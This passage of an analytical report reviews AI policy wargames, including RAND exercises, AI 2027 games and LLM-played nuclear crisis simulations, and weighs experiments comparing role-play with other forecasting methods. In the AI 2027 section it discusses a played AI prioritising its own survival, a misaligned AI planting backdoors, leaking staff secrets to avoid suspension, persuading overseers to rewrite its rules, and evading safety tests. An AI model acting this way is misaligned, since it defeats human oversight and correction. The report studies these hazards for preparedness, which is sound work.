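RAND also reports that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies. This finding follows less directly from the scenario, and the former federal officials could judge it from experience. A governor's security adviser could quickly tell RAND whether this communication gap exists.

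The other large synthesis, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that people could lose their jobs much faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also noticed that if AI produces more while fewer people work, the government collects less income tax just as more people need its help. This follows almost directly from the premise, but it gives officials something to prepare, such as emergency spending powers that take effect when unemployment reaches a set level.

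Players in these economic games repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become as powerful as governments. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players frequently objected when the facilitators suggested that one company could become rich enough to decide everybody's future. The scenarios and players were different, and most of the RAND games took place at least a year later, when AI companies were much larger. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that either group's view is typical of people who play these games.

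### Which findings recur

The most common theme in the RAND exercises is that officials don't know enough. In Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, they don't know who is attacking them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which they don't know whether to believe claims about AI progress. China has announced a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have built it already and asks for government support. The players in all four scenarios ask for better information because the designers have withheld it, so the theme is better evidence of how RAND writes scenarios than of what will happen in the future.

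Players have also repeatedly concluded that the government would depend on private companies. In Robot Insurgency, they noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that the owners of the affected networks would have the information officials needed. After Societal Warfare, RAND recommended forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and after the economic games it recommended that the government learn to evaluate AI systems without relying on companies' reports. Two Moonshots includes this dependence in its plot, but in the other scenarios it came up with less prompting. The finding is plausible but not new, and people in Washington may have believed it before they played.

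In the six runs of Two Moonshots, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had to act, partly because they meant different things by "AGI". The exercise identified assumptions that officials would need to discuss before they could agree on anything else, though it didn't settle who was right.

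The number of games makes the agreement between the reports look stronger than it is. The loss-of-control and economic syntheses both include Business and Civil Society games, and their dates overlap. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games between October 2025 and February 2026, and the loss-of-control synthesis includes a European scenario from about the same time. Adding up the totals would probably count some sessions more than once. Gregory Smith also co-authored the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare and the economic games, which helps keep the method consistent but makes the five reports less independent of one another.

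The analysis may also favour common ideas over rare ones. For the economic games, RAND's researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. If one player in one of the 26 games described a danger that nobody had thought of, an accurate summary of recurring themes could still omit it. The researchers would then have to find it in the original notes, and they would need a reason to look for something that came up only once.

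### Tsunami

RAND has also made a game, Tsunami, about relations between countries that are developing AGI. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) explains that the designers wanted to learn how national leaders might make decisions as they build AGI and introduce it into their societies, while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami covers a longer process than the Day After exercises, in which a group of American officials responds to a single crisis, and it focuses on what countries do to one another during that process.

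The designers say they learned from building Tsunami as well as from playing it. They report lessons about how nations might behave during the development and deployment of AGI, and about how to design games on such subjects. Writing a game's rules can reveal that the designers disagree about a question or that nobody has studied it. For example, to write a rule for what happens when a country puts AGI to work in its economy, they have to decide how fast production grows, who loses their jobs, and whether the army benefits before the factories do.

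Designers who notice a danger in this way have found it through analysis, before anyone plays the game. The finding may be just as useful, but it doesn't support Schelling's claim that play reveals things analysis can't. If the danger is then written into the rules, later players will encounter it because the designers put it there. Anyone reporting on a game should therefore state whether an insight came from the designers or the players, particularly if the report mixes lessons from both.

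### The case for short, repeated exercises

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on laws and policies passed in advance. They expect American policy to develop through crises and specific incidents, so they want officials to have plans ready. They cite Parson's essay to support using games when people don't yet understand how the parts of a problem fit together. They would rather hear from many different groups than study one group at length, because nobody knows which kinds of experience will matter. Busy people are also more likely to attend a two-hour session that requires no preparation.

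When the first report came out, Rich Girven of RAND similarly wrote that the goal was "not prediction but preparedness", and that the exercises could help governments test their assumptions and identify blind spots. By then his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

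The communications problem in Robot Insurgency shows why it is useful to repeat an exercise with different groups. Suppose one group in four would notice the problem. The group in a single long exercise would miss it 75% of the time, while the groups in ten short exercises would all miss it only about 6% of the time. This assumes that the groups think independently, which is less likely if they all come from the same research institutes. Repetition also only helps if somebody records an idea that only one group had.

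Repeating the exercise can't correct a mistake in the scenario, however, because every group receives the same scenario. If escaped AI agents would actually talk to people constantly, a hundred groups could spend two hours preparing for agents that stay silent. Two prewritten turns also can't reveal a danger that takes four or five moves to develop. One long wargame would be a better way to look for that kind of danger, even though it would involve far fewer people.

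RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, as it had done with the information warfare scenario in 1995. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but it makes differences between groups harder to interpret.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs with larger, deliberate changes. Some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, and others may start with better-protected infrastructure or a draft playbook to criticise. This would make the exploratory exercise more like what Bartels calls a game of alternative conditions. Players have said that knowing the attacker's identity would help, but no run has yet shown that it does. If a group learns in the first turn that an AI is responsible and still spends most of the session arguing about Taiwan, quick identification may matter less than the first four groups believed.

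## What have the AI 2027 exercises and other free-form games turned up?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues wrote the rogue AI's behaviour in advance and made it silent. In the AI Futures Project's game, a player decides what the AI says, whom it deceives and when it acts. People who have played this game and others like it describe no clearly new hazard, but they do describe several pathways that may be new. The most interesting of these depend on someone having played the AI.

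### An afternoon that starts in April 2027

The AI 2027 exercises start from a point in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to the project's *About Us* page, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights. The project starts here because it thinks its forecast is not anywhere near robust beyond this point. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

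The exercise has 8 to 14 people play roles such as the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company. The project says it takes four hours, though one player remembered more than six. In a session that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, attended, each 30-minute round represented a few months, and one person played the entire AI safety community. AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players could try whatever they liked, and a facilitator from the project guided the game.

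The project has run more than 30 of these games. Most end with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to world war.

Much of this follows from the starting point. The game begins after China has stolen an American model, and by that point in *AI 2027* the US president has ordered cyberattacks on the leading Chinese company in retaliation. It is therefore unsurprising that cyberattacks occur in the games. The project also reports that the AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. In Adler's session, however, a dice roll decided the AI's values. If other sessions work the same way, that split mostly reflects the odds the designers chose.

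Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has also discussed why so many of the games end with one person taking over the world, according to The Win-Win Podcast's *#39* (2025). The casting may contribute, because a player who represents a whole company has no employees who can refuse her orders. A real chief executive would need the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and guards, although someone with a sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. *AI 2027* already lists the concentration of power in a private company among the US government's worries, so these endings give more emphasis to a known hazard rather than reveal a new one.

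### What a played AI adds

Suppose the players agree to test the AI for dishonesty next month. A scripted AI can respond only if the designers foresaw the test, but a person playing the AI will immediately start thinking about what to do before then. That person also has goals the other players don't know, and so is a separate decision-maker with private information, which Schelling thought a game needed.

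In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing an AI whose values were determined by rolling dice. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. Rolling for values stops the facilitator from deciding in advance that the game will be about a hostile machine, although the designers still choose the range of possible values.

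The obvious weakness of these games is that a human has to play an AI smarter than any human. Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. If a person with half an hour to think finds a way around a safeguard, a superintelligence probably could too, but a person's failure to find one is little evidence that the safeguard would work. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could outthink the people in the room.

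One exchange about *AI 2027* suggests that people playing the AI can miss strategies it might use. In the scenario, researchers find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against its developer, and the company debates whether to suspend it. A reader asked why Agent-4 would wait for the decision when it was running the company's cybersecurity. The reader suggested that it could plant a backdoor, let a competitor steal its weights, or leak damaging facts about the staff who wanted to suspend it. A co-author of the scenario replied that none of this had happened in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He thought the first two strategies might be riskier for the AI than they looked, but he called the objection the best the team had received so far.

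Schelling argued that games produce insights that analysis and discussion cannot. Here one reader, who had the finished story and no time limit, thought of moves that the players hadn't. This doesn't refute Schelling, since the players may also have thought of things no reader would, but it is a reason to have people criticise a scenario as well as play it.

### What the games contributed to *AI 2027*

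AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It reports that researching the scenario and running the games forced the team to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions, and gave them a much better sense of the strategic landscape. It doesn't connect this benefit to any particular event in the story that the team added or changed because of something a player did.

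Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the AI 2027 scenario in a livelier style. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he lists ten subjects on which working on the scenario changed his views, including cyberwarfare, open models and how fast factories could automate. He supports his new views with arguments, historical comparisons, the team's forecasts and a survey of AI researchers, and he doesn't credit any of them to a game.

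*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a later paper from the project, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. One person can do this alone, so it is analysis in Schelling's sense. The games may well have improved *AI 2027*, but the authors were also writing, rewriting and collecting comments at the time, and what they have published doesn't separate the effect of the games from the rest.

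### What two players learned

The project summarizes its 30 or so games in one paragraph, so most of the detail comes from players who chose to write about their own sessions. These personal accounts are not systematic data, and players who learned nothing would have less reason to publish.

In June 2025, Adler wrote that the role gave him a perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. He already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so this was a change of emphasis. The project thanks him for reviewing *AI 2027* before it came out, so he had already read about a misaligned AI in detail, but he still says that playing one changed how he thinks about the risk. This supports Perla and McGrady's claim that acting on events affects people differently from reading about them, though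 it doesn't show that his new view is more accurate than his old one.

A second player took part in two games and came away with a longer list. The first game resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One player played the US government as much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the project expects the real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second game, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved as people would normally expect, and the AIs won easily.

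The player's explanation is that China has less bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has nothing comparable to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't fear losing control of its AI. In the first game, China couldn't get partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

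This is plausible, but two games aren't enough to establish it. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in the second game, which started only about nine months before superintelligence and left China little time. The designers also held a similar view themselves. In *AI 2027*, China has about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI, wants an arms control treaty, and gets nowhere with American diplomats. The games therefore differ in emphasis, which gives people who hope China will lead on caution a reason to worry more about the United States.

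Some of the same player's smaller observations may be worth more.

**Missile strikes made Taiwan more important.** During the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's computing power. If the world has 100 million AI chips and Taiwan makes three million a month, each month's production adds 3% to the total. If missiles destroy 80 million chips, the same production adds 15% to what remains, so controlling Taiwan matters five times as much. *AI 2027* includes American plans to strike Chinese data centres and Chinese officials who urge action against Taiwan, but it treats these as separate options. In the game, the strikes made action against Taiwan more tempting. This is a good candidate for a new pathway because it suggests that any plan to bomb data centres also needs a plan for Taiwan. The finding depends very little on the facilitator, since anyone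 can check the arithmetic.

**An obedient AI persuaded people to change its rules.** The AIs had some respect for OpenAI's real specification of how its models should behave. The player concluded that an AI could follow such rules faithfully and still become dangerous by persuading the people in charge to rewrite them to suit its own values. AI that manipulates people is an old worry, but this route calls for a particular precaution, keeping a model from advising on its own rules. It is a second candidate for a new pathway. Its likelihood depends on how persuasive AI becomes, and the player doubted that real systems will be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

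**The people at the keyboard gained power.** During a struggle for control of an American AI company, it mattered who physically held the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work. Under OpenAI's specification, the AIs' first priority was principles such as human rights, and their second was obeying the system prompt. AIs with different system prompts came into conflict. This may be a third new pathway, because it suggests a safeguard that a general warning about concentrated power wouldn't, which is to require two people to approve every change to the system prompt. It also came partly from OpenAI's specification, which the game's designers didn't write, so they had a better chance of being surprised.

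**The safety tests looked for the wrong thing.** The AI in the second game wanted power but had some ethical limits. The companies mostly tested for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so it passed. In *AI 2027*, tests fail because the AI recognises them. Catching the game's AI would instead require tests for seeking power by acceptable means, and the player didn't think good ones existed. But testers have long known that a test can miss what it doesn't measure, so this is probably closer to a change of emphasis than a new discovery.

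The player didn't claim that any of these ideas was new, and someone would still have to check them against published work other than *AI 2027*. The AI's designers in the real world could also decide differently from the people at the table. Rivalry between AIs, for instance, is already the subject of a scenario on the project's blog, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

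### The facilitator's quick decisions

A commenter in the same thread that proposed crowdsourcing the AI had played both the AI Futures exercise and a shorter game called The Endgame. They wanted to trust that the simulation responded accurately to people's creative strategies, but felt that it was limited by how much time the game master had to make rulings. They also thought the shorter game, which took an hour and a half, had taught them about as much as the longer one.

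The Endgame shows how a free-form game can go wrong. D. Scott Phoenix tested it in Berkeley with about 40 players over three rounds. It had no budgets or other resources, so a team could announce that it was releasing a new model or attacking another country's networks, and only Phoenix's judgement limited what happened. The three people playing the public did little but complain for two rounds, then launched what seemed to be a coup against the US government. The game ended before anyone had to deal with the coup, so players never explored what it might have revealed about public anger at AI.

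Players also disagreed about whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals using models with their safeguards removed. These hazards need different remedies, so a report that "the AI" had seized a power station would have been almost useless.

The organisers of the AI 2027 exercise did not reply to the complaint in that discussion, but they have considered a version without a human facilitator. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, they look for a developer to build an online game in which language models could play the other characters, and they hope that millions of people will eventually play it. Removing the facilitator would relieve the pressure on one person's time, but somebody or something would still have to decide whether a plan works. The organisers want the online game to convey similar content to the original, which is a teaching aim. A reader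 who offered to help had found very little about the rules in the published summary and asked where they were. Without the rules or a record of the rulings, an outsider can't tell which surprises came from the players and which from the facilitator.

### What animal advocates noticed

Most people who play these games come from AI companies, policy or research. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a version about farming. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that the organisers adapted the AI 2027 exercise, with early guidance from the AI Futures Project. The players acted as governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media for four rounds over three hours. The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

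Campaigners ran large protests against the system in Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable meat. Whenever war or high prices threatened, governments put food supply ahead of animal welfare. In the first round, the US government banned meat grown from cells, which kept it off the American market even as other countries invested in alternatives to meat. By the end, the United States and China were close to a world war.

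In one game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, until the company's AI became good enough to replace them and the US government ordered the company to fire them. This should interest even people who don't care about animal farming. Alexander counts employees willing to revolt among the few people who could keep an AI company safe, and the strike suggests that they would lose this power just when it mattered most. But in *AI 2027* the government has already pushed out staff sympathetic to AI safety, with little loss because AI does so much of the work. For AI specialists, the strike therefore changes only the emphasis, though the idea may have been new to the people in Warsaw.

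In a stranger case, a government in the game proposed eating more chicken. Chickens need less feed than pigs for the same amount of meat, which is useful in a war. But it takes dozens of chickens to replace one pig, so far more animals would live in cages. The plan met resistance because pork is culturally important in China, and the organisers wondered whether advocates should encourage people to keep eating pork. Advocates already knew that replacing large animals with small ones increases the number that suffer. But the route from an AI race, through preparations for war, to more caged chickens may be new, and few AI policy experts would have traced it. It emerged partly because the designers had put a chicken-farming programme at the centre of the scenario.

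Other events had more ordinary origins. Some advocacy groups in the game lost their tax-exempt status, but the organisers note that a threat to such groups had been in the news earlier that year. A donor in the game also tried to assassinate the US president. The organisers point out that the political activist Charlie Kirk was killed the day after the game, but this coincidence is not evidence of foresight.

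The organisers had run an earlier version of the animal welfare game, and one participant found it striking that both versions ended the same way, with tension rising between the United States and China and animal welfare pushed aside. But both were descended from the same AI 2027 exercise, so they aren't independent evidence for its forecast. The organisers say that next time they might force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. That would probably produce more ideas about farming, but it would also make it harder for players to neglect animals, and that neglect was one of the game's main results.

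## Do experiments show that role-play sees further than other methods?

None of the AI games described so far had a comparison group. One player in the AI Futures Project's exercise noticed that missile strikes on data centres made Taiwan more valuable, but nobody gave the same scenario to a similar person at a desk to see whether they would notice it too. The most relevant experiments that make this kind of comparison are about forecasting. In them, people who acted out a dispute correctly predicted its outcome about twice as often as people who only thought about it. None of these experiments counted new hazards, and their way of scoring success would have hidden most of them.

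### Predicting how a dispute ended

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared three ways of forecasting, using six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. These included a nurses' strike over pay and Dutch artists' demand for money from their government. Participants read a description of the dispute and a list of possible decisions, and the aim was to identify which one the parties had actually made.

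Some people with no special knowledge of the dispute picked the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, received the same material by email and could use anything they knew. The role-players, mostly students, each took one part, such as a union negotiator or a mediator, and acted out the dispute in a group, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. Green took the group's decision as its forecast.

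Accuracy averaged across the six disputes was 64% for the role-players (158 forecasts), 37% for the game theorists (99 forecasts) and 28% for unaided forecasters (207 forecasts). Random picks from the lists would have been right 27% of the time.

In one of the six disputes, the role-players represented only one side. They acted as directors of a drug company deciding what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the consumers. The game theorists beat the role-players in this case, by 84% to 76%. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, left it out when he reanalysed the results in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). Without it, the game theorists scored 28%, no better than guessing, and the role-players 61%. A single case can't prove much, but this one fits Schelling's view that a game needs two separate centres of decision.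 It also means that Green's results give little support to one-sided exercises like RAND's.

Critics suggested that game theorists might forecast other kinds of conflict better. Green therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, and published the combined results in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgment for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight disputes in which opposing parties dealt with each other.

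| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
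| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play had the highest score in every row. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would win all eight comparisons only about once in 256 tries. Single rows are less reliable. Four of the ten groups that role-played the takeover got it right, but ten groups guessing at random would get at least four right more than a fifth of the time.

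Few people would have predicted the overall result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people interested in conflicts, including academics, business school alumni and police educators, how accurate each method would be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

The result also qualifies the UK Ministry of Defence's warning that a wargame can't establish what will probably happen. In Green's studies, the most common decision among role-play groups matched the real one in seven of the eight disputes, so how often a decision came up was a fairly good guide to events. But these role-plays needed no adjudication, because when players acting as nurses and managers agree on a pay rise, their agreement is the outcome. In an AI exercise, the facilitator would still have to rule on whether an attempt to steal a model succeeded.

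### Imagining the other side

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong used nine disputes to test whether one person could get the benefit of role-play, which takes several people and a free hour, by imagining how each party sees the dispute. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think through the parties' viewpoints before forecasting. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-years 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

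*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, all made by thinking about a conflict without role-playing it. The experts were little more accurate than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. The more experienced experts were no more accurate than the others.

These experiments come closest to supporting Schelling's claim that play can produce what thought and discussion can't. However, having opponents wasn't the only difference between the role-players and the role-thinkers. The role-players also worked in groups and talked for up to an hour. A fairer test of Schelling's claim would include groups that discussed the dispute without taking sides. In the 2002 study, some of the unaided judges did discuss it in pairs, but Green pooled their forecasts with those of people who worked alone. Extra time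 probably doesn't explain the role-players' advantage, since game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a case were right 40% of the time, compared with 36% for those who spent 25 minutes or less.

### Reasons for caution

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two researchers who worked together, Green and Armstrong. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected much of the data for four of the six disputes in the 2002 study. He also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong was open about his part, but his favourable commentary is not an independent check. In a reply to his critics, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study, but no independent replication seems to have followed.

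The comparison with game theorists is also weaker than it looks. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent forecasts. Six of those who declined thought game theory didn't suit such problems. Green later acknowledged that he had no evidence the participants had built formal models, so he may have tested the opinions of game theorists rather than game theory itself.

The choice of disputes could also affect the results. In *Role Playing* (2001), Armstrong warned that researchers who work with past events may pick the ones that would surprise experts, which makes every alternative to expert opinion look good. He and Green both checked for this by comparing easy disputes with hard ones, and found that role-play removed about half of the errors in each group. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the eight disputes are typical, which Green says he can't demonstrate.

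The most serious limit for AI games is probably the number of parties. Armstrong expects role-play to work best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. Very capable AI would be a large change, but Intelligence Rising has four teams and the AI 2027 exercise has up to 14 roles. Armstrong's example of a role-play with many parties is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students have tried since 1908 to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for president. In the 12 contests for which opinion polls also existed, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

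### Choosing from a list

All of these forecasters chose from a list of outcomes, but an unforeseen hazard wouldn't be on such a list. Green showed the role-players the possible decisions before they began and told them to match their own decision to one of these. If a group playing nurses and managers had invented a new arrangement, it would have been counted as the nearest listed option. For six of the eight disputes, researchers also compiled the list after the dispute had ended, so they knew which outcome it had to include. Someone facing a future crisis doesn't have that knowledge. Armstrong advises leaving the choice open when the possible decisions aren't obvious, so as not to overlook one, but open answers are much harder to score.

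The scoring is also based on the most common decision, whereas a new hazard may come up in only one group. The Dutch government gave in to the artists, an outcome reached by four of the 14 role-play groups but predicted in only three of the 60 unaided forecasts and one of the game theorists' 17. Because more groups settled on a compromise, this is the one dispute in which the most common role-play decision was wrong, and it counts as the method's only failure. For somebody looking for neglected dangers, it may be the best result in the study, since more than a quarter of the groups reached an outcome that hardly anyone else predicted. Even so, role-play would only have changed the emphasis, because surrender was already one of the six options on the list.

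Green's introduction includes a story that is closer to discovery. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its remaining electricity generator, and a rival company, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the competing firms in simulated trading. Their behavior in the simulation differed so much from what they expected of the real market that they ignored the result. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", as the company found out to its detriment. The exercise apparently showed the executives something they had not believed beforehand, but this is one manager's recollection, and it doesn't include what the players did.

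### Wargames with a control group

Some researchers run wargames as experiments, in which many groups play the same game and a single condition differs between them. This is a large version of what Bartels calls a game of alternative conditions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used such a game, the International Crisis War Game, to study how cyber weapons might affect a nuclear crisis. The game had 580 players, and the researchers varied the weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear weapons and the means of attacking those systems.

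Schneider and colleagues tested three ideas. Leaders who are unsure whether their weapons will work might strike first, or they might hold back. Leaders who are sure of their technology might launch an aggressive campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces. The researchers report that uncertainty and fear about cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. This result is useful, and a single game could hardly have provided it. If one frightened team had launched its missiles, everyone present would have remembered it, and Levine's complaint about vividness would apply. With 115 teams, the researchers can see whether that team was unusual.

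The control required a simpler game. According to the archive record of Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, teams of three to five people played one side of the crisis for two moves, without adjudication. No live opponent could misread a team's actions, so the experiment left out the interaction that seems to explain Green's results. As this report uses the terms, it is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a wargame.

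Experimental games also tend to begin with a hazard that somebody has already named. *Evidence of the unthinkable* uses data from a game called SIGNAL to examine whether nuclear war becomes more likely when countries have precise, low-yield nuclear weapons or ones that produce a strong electromagnetic pulse. American plans for a new low-yield warhead had revived that debate in 2018, with some analysts arguing in print that such weapons were destabilising and others that they were necessary for stability. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying AI that advises commanders in a nuclear crisis, also a danger that specialists have already described.

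### Whether it matters who plays

The International Crisis War Game drew its players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities, so researchers can compare these groups. Players' backgrounds can't be assigned at random, as teams' scenarios can, so a difference between officers and students might come from their ages or the event at which they played rather than from their professional experience.

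Green's studies include two small comparisons of different kinds of role-players. In the steel dispute, he gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers, and five of these groups were right. Five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles were also right. In the nurses' dispute, he ran two groups of real negotiators, managers and mediators. They argued for an hour and a half without settling, while the student groups typically finished within an hour. When Green asked the professionals how the talks would have ended, both groups chose the real decision, but 16 of the 20 student groups had also reached it. Armstrong cites an older review of political role-playing that also found similar results with experts and novices.

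The choice of players may still matter for finding unforeseen hazards. The forecasting studies measured whether groups behaved like the real parties, not whether anyone in the group knew something the designers didn't. Students can act out a pay dispute because the motives are familiar. They are much less likely to know that a hospital depends on a particular data centre, and a group without that knowledge can't find the hazard, however well it plays its roles.

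### Games against other ways of finding hazards

A direct test would compare how many distinct, valid hazards four methods produce for the same problem: a game, group brainstorming, people working separately, and structured hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail. None of the experiments above did this. Green's comparison comes closest, but he wrote that he was not investigating whether the methods were good for generating strategic ideas. Armstrong guessed that brainstorming would beat game theory at finding alternative solutions, but he offered no evidence and didn't extend the guess to role-play.

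Such a test would have to allow for cost. Green assumed that a student's time costs at most a sixth as much as an expert's, so a role-play with six students costs about the same as one expert working alone for the same time. Suppose six students each spend an hour listing hazards and together come up with 30 different ones. Six students in a game might spend most of that hour negotiating and try four dangerous moves in total. The game would almost certainly find fewer hazards. It could be the better method only if its four included some that never occur to people making lists, and the forecasting experiments don't show how often that happens.

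The experiments do suggest a way to combine the two methods. People working separately could list the 30 dangers, and role-play could then show which of those dangers rivals would create under pressure. Role-play suits the second step because it has outperformed the alternatives at predicting what opposing parties will do.

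## What changes when language models play the roles?

Schneider and colleagues needed 580 people to vary a nuclear crisis systematically. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such variations easier to run. An organiser can give them the same briefing as often as she likes, change one sentence, and run the whole set again. According to War on the Rocks, hundreds of runs take hours, whereas dozens of games with people take months.

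As with RAND's short exercises, repetition gives a rare idea more chances to come up. An idea that occurs in one game out of 100 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 games. But repetition doesn't help find a danger if the model would never produce the idea.

### A tabletop exercise in under a minute

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, free software in which language models can write the scenario, play every role, adjudicate, and answer questions about the game afterwards. People can take over any of these jobs. Hogan and Brennen say a game played only by models should be called a "simulated wargame", since a wargame needs human players. Most earlier automated games made the models choose moves from a menu, but in Snow Globe the models describe their moves in their own words, which is much closer to free play.

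One of the two demonstrations simulated an AI incident using HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws a random incident and then a series of injects. In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. A single model stands in for the group of managers. It proposes an apology, an investigation, a product recall if the robot proves faulty, and new safety protocols. An inject then reveals that employees are furious that they weren't kept informed, and the model proposes open forums, press releases and training. The software finishes a full game in less than a minute, while a group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

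The answers are sensible, but they mention no danger that wasn't already on the incident card. No manager in this company suggests getting rid of the video of the accident or blaming the child. Perla and McGrady accused designers of leaving their own side's misconduct out of a game, but here it was the player who left it out. The exercise also had no opponent who could exploit the company's difficulties.

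The second demonstration did have two sides, the leaders of two fictional countries in dispute over a province. Another model acted as umpire and turned their plans into a story of what happened next. Hogan and Brennen wanted the story to include events that no leader had ordered, such as riots, and found that adding three words to the umpire's instructions, "Include unexpected consequences," was enough. In the published example, several of the province's leaders then unexpectedly defect. The instruction is useful for keeping a game lively, but it would be a mistake to report the defection as a finding, because the umpire was told to produce a surprise.

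Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, objects that in such games a model's language determines both what the players attempt and what happens in the game. In the invented 2029 game, one person thought of the burglary and another decided how hard it would be. If one model does both jobs, the same mistaken belief about government buildings may lead it to propose the burglary and rule it easy. Matlin argues that nobody should use these games to inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. For now, Matlin would use them to stress-test the models.

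### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), tests the models themselves. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Each model chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

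Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. The one exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because it appears to count every choice from limited nuclear use upwards, including two options that are threats rather than strikes. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a rule that simulates accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

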